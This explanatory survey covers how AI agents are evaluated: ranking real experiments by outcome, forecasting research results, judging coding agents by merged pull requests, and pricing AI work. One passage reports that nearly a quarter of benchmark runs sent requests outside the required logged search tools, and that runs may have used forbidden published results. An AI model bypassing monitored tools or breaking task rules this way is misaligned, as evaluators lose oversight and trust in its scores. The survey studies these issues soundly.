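Science Prediction Universe, released in November 2026, has 116 tasks in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine. An agent reads the description of a set of real experiments and ranks them by the quantity the researchers measured. In one task, thirteen chemical reactions differ only in one additive, and the agent has to order them from lowest to highest yield. The agent gets up to eight hours, a computer with a graphics processor, and web access.

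The score is the rank correlation between the submitted and measured orders, which is −1 if the agent gets the order exactly backwards. If there are no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of experiments and d is the difference between an experiment's predicted and measured rank. Suppose an agent ranks five reactions and swaps the two lowest and the two highest. Four reactions are each one place off, so Σd² is 4 and the score is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. That looks excellent, but a random order of five items scores at least 0.8 about one time in fifteen. Tu and colleagues therefore calculated a threshold for each task that random rankings exceed only 5% of the time.

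The 100 public tasks come from 85 recent papers in Nature Portfolio journals. Of the thirteen combinations of model and settings tested, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best mean score on these tasks, 0.478. But Anthropic's safety filter for biological risks stopped it on 56 tasks, so its score is based on the other 44 and adjusted for their difficulty. The best agent that completed every task was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at medium effort, with 0.431. The agents beat the chance threshold on 34% to 52% of the tasks they completed. In the median run, which scored 0.40, the agent ordered 64% of the pairs of experiments correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

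The other 16 tasks are private and come from four series of unpublished experiments on antibodies, chemical reactions and battery electrolytes. Twelve of the thirteen configurations ranked them significantly better than chance.

| Agent | Public mean | Public tasks scored | Private mean | Private tasks scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.478 | 44 | 0.420 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra (medium effort) | 0.431 | 100 | 0.297 | 12 |
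| Claude Opus 5 | 0.424 | 99 | 0.405 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.254 | 100 | 0.324 | 16 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.227 | 98 | 0.392 | 15 |

The public tasks separate six stronger configurations from seven weaker ones, but there are too few private tasks to confirm this. On the private tasks, no two agents differed significantly, and Qwen3.8-Max, which came last on the public tasks, did about as well as Claude Opus 5.

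The agents' scores on the private tasks depended mostly on what the laboratory had measured. All thirteen agents scored between 0.89 and 0.95 when they ranked ten electrolytes by how well they conduct ions. None scored above 0.07 when they ranked eight electrolytes by the range of voltages each can withstand, and the lowest score was −0.55.

Experts designed the private tasks from results that the laboratories had already measured, so the tasks reach the middle of the three levels. Tu and colleagues nevertheless call them a prospective test.

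### Keeping published answers out

The public tasks are easier to contaminate. Their source papers appeared between January 2025 and August 2026, and Claude Opus 5's stated knowledge cutoff is May 2026, so its training data may include many of the results. For the newest models, these tasks don't reliably meet even the lowest level, and the benchmark relies on other safeguards.

Tu and colleagues kept the measured values in a separate container that the agent couldn't reach, and scored only the order it submitted. They gave the experiments anonymous labels in random order and didn't identify the source paper. Submitting the experiments in the order given scored 0.03, so the layout didn't reveal the answer.

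The instructions forbade agents to look up the source study or similar results, or to reconstruct them from memory. Agents had to use search tools that recorded their requests, and had to stop if a permitted search revealed a forbidden result. But the tools did not block requests, and almost a quarter of runs sent at least one request outside them, usually to download software.

Software then searched all the agents' tool outputs for the source paper's title or identifying numbers. It flagged 110 of the 1,300 public runs, which scored 0.053 higher than unflagged ones after adjustment for the agent and the task. This is weak evidence of a small benefit (p = 0.094). The search can't detect answers that a model remembered. In 42% of the scored runs, the agent reported recalling some relevant results, but these runs didn't score detectably higher. The private tasks are better evidence than the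 public ones that the agents can predict results they haven't seen.

### Choosing tasks by one model's scores

Tu and colleagues selected one public task for each of 29 subfields, and 71 more for their scientific quality, the computing they required and their "informative difficulty". They judged difficulty mainly by how well GPT-6 Astra had done in trial runs.

This can distort the comparison between agents, because different agents are good at different tasks. Suppose agents A and B each score 0.6 on half of all possible tasks and 0.2 on the rest, and the tasks A is good at are unrelated to the tasks B is good at. If the organizers keep only tasks on which A scored 0.2, A's average falls from 0.4 to 0.2 while B's stays at 0.4.

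The agents in the benchmark do have lasting strengths and weaknesses on particular tasks. By the paper's estimate, these account for 49% of the variation in scores, compared with 20% from differences between repeated runs. A task that was unusually hard for Astra in the trial would probably be hard for it again. If the organizers favoured such tasks, the public scores understate Astra relative to its rivals, but they didn't measure the effect or report the trial scores. Nobody used model scores to choose the private tasks, and Astra did no better than its rivals on those, though the intervals are too wide to be conclusive.

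### When agents agree with one another

On an average public task, the correlation was 0.52 between two agents' rankings but only 0.33 between an agent's ranking and the measurements. On one cancer task, eleven agents' rankings had a correlation of 0.90 with each other but only 0.27 with the measurements.

Some of this gap would exist even if every agent submitted the best possible prediction, because they would agree completely but measurement errors would still keep their scores below 1. The agents also assumed too often that a result would rise or fall steadily with a variable such as temperature or concentration. When the experiments differed in such a variable, a quarter of the submitted rankings followed it almost exactly, compared with 11% of the measured rankings.

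In one task, thirteen agents ranked four temperatures by how a strain sensor's electrical resistance responded at each. Ten ranked them from lowest to highest or highest to lowest, and scored 0.222 or −0.222. Claude Opus 5.5 spent more than seven hours modelling the contacts between grains in the sensor's film, ranked the highest temperature last for reasons specific to the material, and scored 0.978.

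The benchmark somewhat overstates this weakness. Tu and colleagues avoided series of experiments in which the result always rose or always fell as one number increased, since a model could rank those just by extending the trend. Agents would probably do better on an ordinary sample of experiments, where simple trends are more common.

Shared mistakes also limit what an evaluator can learn by comparing models with one another. The average of all the agents' rankings scored 0.081 higher than the average submission, because some of their errors cancelled out. But errors that every agent makes don't cancel, and an evaluator can find them only by measurement.

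More computing didn't help either. GPT-6 Astra typically worked 4.8 times as long at maximum effort as at medium effort and scored no higher. The agents often did careful calculations of the wrong quantity. In one task, they had to rank 271 water-based gels by the force needed to pull them off glass. The measured order mostly followed the gels' composition, but one agent ranked them by how strongly their ingredients stick to silica and scored −0.38.

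### Knowing which results are predictable

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human specialists on 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The experiments all came from papers published after March 31, 2025. The researchers chose that date because it fell after the models' cutoffs, and they switched off web search. Experts in each subfield wrote the questions, and a separate group of experts, three quarters of them with doctorates, answered them.

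The 15 models answered 14% to 26% of the questions correctly, and the experts about 20%. About 40% of the questions were multiple choice with three or four options. Guessing on those and getting the rest wrong would score 10% to 13%, so neither group did very well. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.2, date from late 2025, so the result is weak evidence of how today's models compare with experts.

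The experts were much better than the models at judging when they were likely to be right. Both rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. The experts got about 5% right on the questions they rated least feasible and about 80% on those they rated most feasible. The models got about 20% right whatever rating they gave.

This difference matters more to a laboratory than overall accuracy does. A chemist could skip the experiments whose results she rates as highly predictable, and her predictions would still be right about four times in five. She couldn't rely on a model's ratings in the same way. The experts' overall accuracy was only 20%, though, so they can't have given the top rating to more than about a fifth of the questions, which limits how many experiments she could skip.

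The models also did better on the questions that the *experts* had rated as predictable, so specialists could decide which of a model's predictions to trust. Newer agents may still be bad at judging their own accuracy. In 63 of the runs by Tu and colleagues, an agent estimated its own score, and these estimates had almost no correlation (0.13) with the real scores.

Scores in SciPredict depend on judgment as well as experimental outcomes. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored the free-form answers, about a third of the total, using criteria written by experts. A second judge gave similar results. For numerical questions, the experts chose a range of acceptable values to allow for variation between experiments, so the scores also depend on how wide they made each range.

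### Which research idea will work better

AI research suits this kind of test because its experiments run on computers. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of making a model ignore its safety training. A system had to predict which method did better on most of the paper's benchmarks. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one method published after the stated knowledge cutoff of GPT-4.1, the main model they used.

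Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, with the two methods in opposite orders, and counted a model as right only if it chose the correct method both times. Untrained models scored about 50%, and GPT-4.1 scored 77% after training on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs. Tossing a coin each time would give a score of 25%, so the untrained models did a little better than 50% suggests, though they were probably not much better than chance.

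The researchers then compared the trained system with 25 specialists on 45 pairs about language models. The system got 29 right (64.4%), while the majority view of five specialists per pair got 22 (48.9%). Using only the best specialist on each topic would have raised the human score to 60.0%, but Wen and colleagues picked those specialists based on their answers to the same questions, so luck inflated that score. The system's lead of seven pairs over the majority is too small to establish how much better it is.

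To test the system on unpublished results, Wen and colleagues used 35 ideas from an earlier study. An AI agent had proposed about half of them and human researchers the rest. Researchers had then implemented each idea, which took 103 hours on average. Each idea formed a pair with the existing method it was meant to improve on, and removing ties left 33 pairs. The system correctly predicted which method did better in 21 of them, or 63.6%. Someone guessing at random would get at least that many right about 8% of the time. The study doesn't report how many of the new ideas beat the existing methods. If most of them failed, always choosing the existing method might have done as well.

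Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got a similar result with a much smaller model. They trained it on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, and it scored 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without this training. But their main test set contains ideas from the same years as the training set, so some of the results probably predate the models' cutoffs. To address this, they built a separate set of 705 pairs from 2024 onward.

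Choosing between two ideas doesn't require predicting how much better one is. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models could predict an experiment's actual score, using 1,173 experiments that AI agents and human researchers had already run on four unreleased AI research tasks. A model read the description of an experiment, along with the earlier experiments in the same series and their scores, and predicted the next score.

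Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the average size of the change between consecutive earlier scores in the series. For example, if the earlier scores were 0.50, 0.54, 0.52 and 0.58, the average change would be 0.04, and a prediction that missed by 0.02 would have a scaled error of 0.5. Always predicting the last score gave an average scaled error of 0.608, and always predicting the best score so far gave 0.561.

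Even a perfect forecaster would make some errors, because training the same model twice with different random starting values gives slightly different scores. Judging from 24 of the experiments, which were run nine times each, a forecaster who knew the true average score of every experiment would still have an error of about 0.211. This is a lower bound, since it leaves out differences in how a programmer might carry out the same instructions.

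With an error of roughly 0.41, the best models have closed about half of the gap between repeating the last score and this noise floor. They have closed a little over 40% of the gap if it is measured from repeating the best score so far, which is the better simple rule. Jaffe and Sherburn extend the trend to estimate that models will close 90% of the gap around October 2030. That assumes progress stays on its present curve, and there are no data near the floor to support this.

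### Experiments on people

In an earlier study, from 2024, Luke Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict the effects of many experiments, mainly psychology and political science surveys that showed different messages to different groups. They had the model simulate participants' answers, then calculated the effects from them. According to *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative strength of the effects, often more reliably than human experts, and did so for unpublished studies too. A version of the work appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

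Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, fine-tuned a small model on 2.9 million answers from participants in 210 experiments. On studies left out of the fine-tuning, its predictions matched the distribution of real answers 26% better than the original model's did. However, the original model may already have been trained on text about those studies.

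In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) had models predict the size of effects directly. Economists often register a plan before an experiment, describing the treatment, the people involved and the outcomes they will measure. Vivalt gave the models these plans but no web access, and compared their predictions with results that first became public after each model's stated cutoff. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers. She measured effects in standard deviations, which makes it possible to compare effects on, for example, income and school grades.

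On 862 questions from 21 papers, half of GPT-6 Astra's predictions were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect. Most of the effects were small, so a better measure is the improvement over always predicting no effect. That rule had an average squared error of 0.040, while Astra's was 0.021.

Some of that remaining error comes from the experiments. A study of a few hundred people gives only an estimate of the true effect. If f is the forecast, τ the true effect and SE the study's standard error, the expected squared error is

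(f − τ)² + SE².

Like the Brier score, this combines an avoidable error and an unavoidable one. Vivalt subtracted SE² where she could obtain it, which reduced Astra's error to 0.0145, compared with 0.038 for always predicting no effect. With this adjustment, Astra's error was about 62% lower than that of the simple rule, instead of 47% lower, although the adjusted figures cover only 538 of the questions.

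The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly well calibrated. Their 80% intervals contained the reported effect about 80% of the time, and errors tended to be larger when the intervals were wider. This is much better calibration than in SciPredict, but the reason is unclear because the two studies used different models, questions and ways of expressing confidence.

Vivalt compares the models with simple rules, so her results don't show whether the models beat economists. A few papers also account for much of the error. Only 39 of 100 candidate papers qualified, because each needed public results and a plan detailed enough to make questions from.

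### Errors in the measured result

All these scores treat the measured result as ground truth, but repeating an experiment can give a different answer. Measurement noise limits how well any prediction can do. Suppose that the true yields in a set of reactions vary with a variance of V, and each measurement adds random error with a variance of σ². If the researchers average k repeated measurements, called *replicates*, the highest correlation that a perfect forecaster can expect is

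√(V / (V + σ²/k)).

If the two variances are equal, the limit is 0.71 with one measurement and 0.89 with four. The formula is for ordinary correlation, but rank correlation behaves similarly. A score of 0.478 would look considerably better against a limit of 0.71 than against 1. Tu and colleagues used replicates for the private tasks and avoided groups of public experiments with nearly equal results, but didn't estimate the limit that noise sets.

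Replicates also miss some errors. Samples measured side by side on one plate share the same batch of chemicals, instrument and technician, so they can agree closely and all be wrong. Another laboratory may get a different result. Tu and colleagues cite a 2012 article in which C. Glenn Begley and Lee Ellis reported that scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen could confirm the findings of only 6 of 53 landmark cancer studies. If a published result is wrong, a system that predicts the correct one loses points. Tu and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by favouring research groups with a good record in the relevant methods.

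Selective publication is a different problem, because researchers tend to publish experiments that worked. Suppose that 100 of 200 new methods beat the existing one, and their inventors publish 90 of the successes but only 10 of the failures. Always predicting that the new method wins would be right half the time overall but 90% of the time in the published papers. Wen and colleagues found that their system was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older method had won, so it wasn't simply favoring the newer one. It could still have relied on subtler shortcuts, such as recognizing the kind of benchmark that authors choose because their method does well on it.

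Turning a paper into a test question can add mistakes. Wen and colleagues used a language model to extract the results, then had students check them against the papers. In the first round, 11% of the sampled labels were wrong, often because the model had assumed that higher was better for a measure such as error rate. By the fourth round, 2.5% were wrong.

### Predictions recorded before the experiment

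Recording predictions before an experiment runs removes the problem of selective publication, provided that the researchers also decide in advance what counts as the result and commit to reporting every result. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt that explicitly asks a model to predict the outcome of a single run of an experiment rather than an average over repeated runs, which would be easier to predict. The prompt also tells the model not to draw conclusions from the possibility that the experiment has already taken place, so the wording alone doesn't guarantee that the prediction came first.

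*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) describes its evidence as a preregistered, prospective validation, the design that the strictest level requires. It studies whether simulated people can help researchers try out survey questions, which is a narrower problem than predicting the effect of a treatment.

The amount of work required is probably one reason why most of the studies here stop at a lower level. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 85 pairs of ideas to confirm that a system that is right 65% of the time does better than a coin toss. At the 103 hours per idea in the study that Wen and colleagues drew on, that is almost 8,800 hours of work. Agents that run their own computer experiments could greatly reduce this. In one variant of TasteVal, Claude Opus 5 commonly wrote down numerical predictions before its experiments finished, and an evaluator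 could score those predictions as the results came in.

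## Does a merged pull request show that a coding agent did good work?

A merge shows that someone with control over a project accepted a change. It is weaker evidence that the agent is good at its job, because the decision also depends on the project, on who submitted the change and on how carefully anyone reviewed it.

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a project's files, edits them and runs programs to check the result. The agent, or a developer acting on its behalf, then opens a pull request. Software runs the project's automated checks, and reviewers can comment or ask for revisions. Somebody with the right to change the main copy of the code then merges the pull request or closes it, though some are forgotten and stay open.

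These decisions are attractive as labels because maintainers know their project better than an outside grader does, and they decide quickly. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) reports a median wait of under an hour for pull requests by OpenAI's Codex, nine hours for Cognition's Devin and 13 hours for GitHub's Copilot, whereas ForecastBench needs 50 days to rank a new system. But a decision that takes less than an hour may not have involved much checking.

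### Passing the tests and convincing a maintainer

Most benchmarks for coding agents judge code with automated tests instead of maintainers. SWE-bench Verified, one of the best known, has 500 real issues (reports of bugs or missing features) from 12 open-source projects. An agent succeeds on an issue if its *patch*, a set of edits to the code, passes the tests for that issue.

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of whether maintainers would accept such patches. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects: scikit-learn (machine learning), Sphinx (documentation) and pytest (testing). They reviewed 296 patches from five AI models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, and 265 of the patches had passed the tests. Reviewers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written a patch. They either accepted it or requested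 changes, and gave their main reason.

Maintainers can disagree about the same code, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. They accepted only 68%. METR divided every acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time got an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the pass rate on the tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise in their decisions.

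METR's published intervals don't account for uncertainty in the baseline. With 47 patches, the true acceptance rate for human code could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 80%, so a raw rate of 34% could correspond to an adjusted score between about 43% and 62%. This uncertainty is too small to explain the gap, but the figure of one half is only approximate.

Maintainers refused some patches over style or the project's conventions. Other refusals were more serious, because the patch broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem, although it had passed the tests. METR also repeated the analysis counting a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, a standard that about 85% of the human patches met. The models' scores were still roughly half of what the tests suggested, so demands for finishing touches don't explain the gap.

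These were hypothetical reviews on private copies of the projects, not actual merges. The maintainers couldn't run the usual automated checks. The agents had one attempt, whereas human contributors can normally revise a patch after feedback, and the human patches in the baseline were the final versions from that process. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. Newer models may also do better. The study shows that a test suite checks only part of what a maintainer cares about, and the 68% baseline shows that merge decisions are noisy too.

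### How often agents' pull requests succeed

Real merge decisions are available in much larger numbers. The AIDev dataset contains pull requests by coding agents on the code-hosting site GitHub. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,596 of them, from projects that at least 100 users had starred.

| Agent | Pull requests | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 82.6% |
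| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.2% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59.0% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43.0% |
| All five | 33,596 | 71.5% |

Another 21.6% had been closed without being merged, and 6.9% were still open when the data were collected. The overall merge rate mostly reflects Codex, which produced almost two thirds of the pull requests. The other four agents together had a merge rate of 51%.

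The merge rate also depended on the task. It was 84% for documentation but 55% for changes meant to speed up a program. This doesn't explain Codex's lead, since Codex had the highest rate for nearly every kind of task. To find out whether it wrote better code, an evaluator has to know why the other pull requests weren't merged.

In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read the comments, test results and later edits for 353 rejected pull requests from the same dataset, each of which had at least one comment from a person. In 35.7% of cases the agent had clearly failed, for example because its change didn't work. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as duplicating someone else's change or going stale. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection, often because somebody had closed the pull request without comment.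 The agent's mistakes could therefore account for between 36% and 69% of the rejections.

The reasons can change how two agents compare. In the data that Peralta and colleagues sampled from, projects rejected 46% of Devin's pull requests and 29% of Codex's. But the agent had clearly failed in only 24% of Devin's rejections, compared with 48% of Codex's. Multiplying the two rates gives

- Devin: 0.46 × 0.24 ≈ 11% of all pull requests were clear failures
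- Codex: 0.29 × 0.48 ≈ 14% of all pull requests were clear failures

If every unexplained rejection were also the agent's fault, the figures would be about 25% for Devin and 24% for Codex. Codex's apparent lead disappears either way. The sample included only 153 rejections for Devin and 113 for Codex, too few to show which agent fails less often.

Ehsani and colleagues examined 600 unmerged pull requests, 562 of which were still accessible. Most commonly, in 228 cases, no person had engaged with the pull request. Another 142 duplicated existing work, and only 133 had faults in the code, such as failed tests or missing logic. Peralta and colleagues found a higher share of faulty code, probably because their study left out pull requests that nobody had commented on.

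Judging an agent by its merges can also overstate the quality of its work. Peralta and colleagues inspected 364 merged pull requests and found that 15.4% had needed a reviewer's help. In half of these, the agent revised its work after feedback, and in the other half the reviewer edited the code. The help mostly concerned missing tests, configuration and local conventions. Reviewers helped with 29 of Copilot's 49 merges but only 1 of Codex's 167. About 79% of the merges had no visible feedback, which could mean that the code was good or that nobody examined it closely.

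### How the choice of project can reverse a comparison

Projects differ in how readily they accept changes, and agents aren't spread evenly among them. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, studied 349,156 pull requests for files that software reads to set up servers, networks and access permissions. They looked separately at undisclosed agent work, meaning pull requests from an ordinary account that contained traces of an agent, such as a line naming it as co-author.

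These undisclosed pull requests had a merge rate of 87.4%, compared with 78.9% for human ones. But when Barrak and colleagues compared pull requests within the same repository, adjusting for size, tool and month, the agents' merge rate was 4.0 percentage points lower than the human rate. The agents' higher overall rate seems to come from where people used them. Human pull requests also had a higher merge rate in repositories with undisclosed agent work (86.2%) than elsewhere (75.6%).

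Suppose, as a made-up example, that one project accepts most changes and another is strict. People send 100 pull requests to each, while agents send 180 to the lenient project and 20 to the strict one.

| | Human pull requests merged | Agent pull requests merged |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient project | 90 of 100 (90%) | 153 of 180 (85%) |
| Strict project | 60 of 100 (60%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Both together | 150 of 200 (75%) | 164 of 200 (82%) |

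In an example of Simpson's paradox, the agents' merge rate is 5 points lower in each project but 7 points higher overall, because nine tenths of their pull requests went to the project that accepts almost everything.

The same problem affects comparisons between agents. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, collected closed pull requests from 489 popular Python projects. Codex had 5,451 of 6,057 merged (90%) and Claude Code 166 of 219 (76%). They then fitted a model that accounted for the agent, the stage of the project and how readily each repository accepts changes. The adjusted merge rates were 84.3% for Claude Code and 73.5% for Codex. This difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.18), so the study doesn't show that Claude Code is better, but it does show that Codex's lead in the raw counts is unreliable.

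Comparisons within one project can still be unfair. People may give agents the easier tasks, and they use pull requests for different purposes. Barrak and colleagues estimate that about 29% of the refused human pull requests were never meant to be merged, for example because they were trials, compared with about 3% for undisclosed agents. The human merge rate therefore understates how often people succeed when they try to get code merged. Agents' merge rate fell furthest below people's for software upgrades, but many refused upgrades had gone stale or been replaced by a later one.

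*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) collected the outcomes of human pull requests in June 2026, up to eleven months later than those of agents' pull requests. This would have given a human pull request much longer to succeed than an agent's from the same day, so the study counted any human pull request resolved after the agents' cutoff as still open.

### Who submits the code and who accepts it

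A developer who submits an agent's code in a pull request under her own name has probably discarded or repaired its worst attempts. Barrak and colleagues found a merge rate of 86.6% for Copilot's work when a developer submitted it, and 70.3% when Copilot opened the pull request itself. For Devin the rates were 65.9% and 42.8%, although developers submitted only 88 of its pull requests. Differences in the projects and tasks may also explain some of the gap.

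The person who submits the work is often the one who accepts it. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that the same account submitted and merged 77.5% of merged agent pull requests, compared with 57.6% of human ones. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) points out that the developer who asked for the code is an independent reviewer if the agent is considered the author, but is approving her own work if the agent is considered a tool.

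Even when an agent's code is reviewed, the reviewer may be another AI. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, among agent pull requests that received any review, AI agents did all the reviewing in 57.6% of cases and people did all of it in 8.1%. A merge that follows an AI review is still a real event, but it may rest on a model's judgement, which evaluators hoped to avoid by using outcomes.

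The gap in acceptance between agents' and people's pull requests is smaller when insiders' decisions are excluded. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that in five projects, 41% of agent pull requests, almost all of them Devin's, were merged, compared with 80% of human ones. Third parties approved 35% of the agent pull requests and 53% of the human ones, and approved pull requests had the same merge rate whoever wrote them. These results suggest that many human contributors could merge their own changes without anyone else's approval.

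The same study describes a pull request in which an agent proposed deleting some code from the project crewAI to make the program faster. Two minutes later, a project member's account posted a review by "a crew of AI Agents", but nobody approved the change, and Devin closed the pull request eight days later for inactivity. The project merged the same deletion when a human submitted it. The same thing happened with two other speed improvements by agents in crewAI.

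### Following the code after the merge

Since a merge may involve little checking, researchers have looked for later signs of problems, such as a second pull request that repairs the first. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) tracked 4,505 merged agent pull requests for 30 days. Possible repairs followed 22.9% of them, but the researchers could verify a fix for only 4.5%, mostly by using a language model as the judge. The verified rate for human pull requests was 2.6%. Within the same repositories, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for humans.

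Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found no such disadvantage when they compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with 2,275 human ones and traced later bugs back to the changes that introduced them. The agents' changes were about as likely as the human ones, or less likely, to have caused a bug, and most differences weren't significant. The two studies used different projects and definitions of a problem, so it's unclear whether agents' merged code is worse. If it is, the difference seems to affect only a few merges in a hundred within the first month.

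Another measure is how long the code stays unchanged. Some published studies have found that agent code lasts longer than human code, while others have found that it lasts about as long or less long. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tried to find out why these studies disagree by analysing one set of 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 88 ways. They used the *hazard ratio*, which compares how likely agent and human lines are to be changed at any moment after the merge. A ratio below 1 means the agent's lines last longer.

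For agents that work under a developer's supervision, mainly Copilot, the ratio was usually below 1. It was 0.76 when the researchers compared lines within the same project and counted each pull request equally. Devin's results depended on the method. When Rahman and colleagues compared code across projects and treated every line as independent, Devin's code was changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses. But lines in one project often change together. When the researchers allowed for this, only three analyses still showed a difference, no more than they got from randomly shuffled labels. No analysis showed a difference when they compared lines within the same project.

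Apparently minor choices about which files to count can have a large effect. Some human pull requests copied in large amounts of other people's code, which projects tend to replace all at once. With these files included, 50% of the lines in human pull requests had been changed, compared with 30% without them. This made the agents look better, although their code was the same.

Even a perfect measurement of how long code survives would be hard to interpret, because developers edit good code to add features, and bad code can survive for years if nobody uses it.

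### Why few reverts can be a poor sign of quality

A *revert* undoes an earlier change, so it seems like a clear sign that merging the change was a mistake. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, active developers averaged 44 pull requests a month, up from 21, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored.

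A merge in 2026 was weaker evidence of quality than a merge in 2024, although both counted the same toward the target, because the review process had changed. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The merge rate fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, so quality had held up judged by these two measures alone.

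Lenient review doesn't affect the revert rate in the same way, since faulty code that slips through should cause more reverts. He and colleagues take the flat revert rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold, so reverts' share of pull requests can fall by about a fifth even as developers undo more changes. Reverts also miss bugs that nobody has noticed or that someone repairs in another way, and code that works today but will be hard to maintain. Nachuma and Zibran point out that some reverts have nothing to do with faults, because a project may undo a change after deciding on a different design.

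### Releases and downloads

Merged code is useful only when it reaches users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined records of AI use with the GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers. They estimated that successive generations of tools increased the number of commits, the sets of changes that developers save, by a cumulative 40% (tools that complete lines of code), 140% (agents that work interactively) and 180% (agents that work on their own).

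The gains were much smaller for released software. In four major app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage. They attribute the smaller gains to steps that still depend on people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that when AI becomes 10% cheaper relative to human work, its use relative to human work rises by only about 2.5%.

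Releases and usage are harder to inflate than merges, because a company can't attract users by relaxing its code review. They are a good check on claims about the productivity of AI tools in general, but much less useful for grading a particular agent. One release may contain hundreds of changes by different people and agents, and its popularity also depends on marketing, price and competition. Evaluators also have to wait longer for release and usage data.

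### What a test costs the maintainers

An evaluator could avoid many of these problems by randomly assigning the same kinds of tasks to different agents and submitting all the results to the same projects under similar accounts. However, every submission takes time from maintainers, many of them volunteers, who never agreed to be part of a test. Ehsani and colleagues found 13 pull requests in their sample that contained only setup or trial changes, some with titles such as "testing DO NOT MERGE".

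Rejected work takes about as much of reviewers' attention as accepted work. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports that projects rejected 46% of the agent-written fixes it examined, and that rejected fixes received about as many comments as merged ones, which had a median of two. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Heavier loads can also make merge decisions a less reliable measure of an agent's work, because tired reviewers are more likely to approve code without reading it closely or to close it without giving a reason.

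To avoid imposing on the projects, METR paid its maintainers by the hour and kept the patches in private copies. It also paid a bonus to reviewers whose peers rated their reviews highly, which gave them a reason to be careful. But because the patches stayed in private copies, the reviewers didn't have to maintain the code they accepted.

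## Do payment and profit measure the quality of AI work?

Payment is usually better evidence of quality than a reviewer's approval, because the client gives up money for the work. But in most published figures for what AI systems "earn", nobody paid for the AI's work. Researchers collect jobs that clients once paid people to do, have an AI system redo them, and credit the system with the original price if its version passes a test. Counting that price as earnings assumes that a client would have bought the AI's version.

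### Old jobs at their original prices

OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, published in 2025, is an early example. It contains more than 1,400 software jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, with payouts totalling $1 million, according to *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025). In some jobs the model writes code, and automated tests check whether the program works correctly. In the others, the model reads competing proposals for solving a problem and has to pick the one the original manager chose. A model earns the full price of each job it gets right and nothing for the rest.

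SWE-Lancer's tests and its comparison with managers' choices only approximate the client's decision. The tests could miss the kinds of faults that maintainers in METR's study found in patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. The managers' choices were real decisions, but a proposal that a manager turned down might have worked just as well. Leading models failed most of the tasks when SWE-Lancer came out.

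Other benchmarks vary in how closely they follow real payments. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* uses estimated prices for its own set of more than 1,100 programming tasks. It reports an average of $306 per task and a total of $1.6 million, but 1,100 tasks at that average would total about $340,000. *UpBench* (2025) uses 322 Upwork jobs with verified payments and grades the work against a checklist of the requirements in each job post, such as file types and formatting. All of its jobs are simple and well defined.

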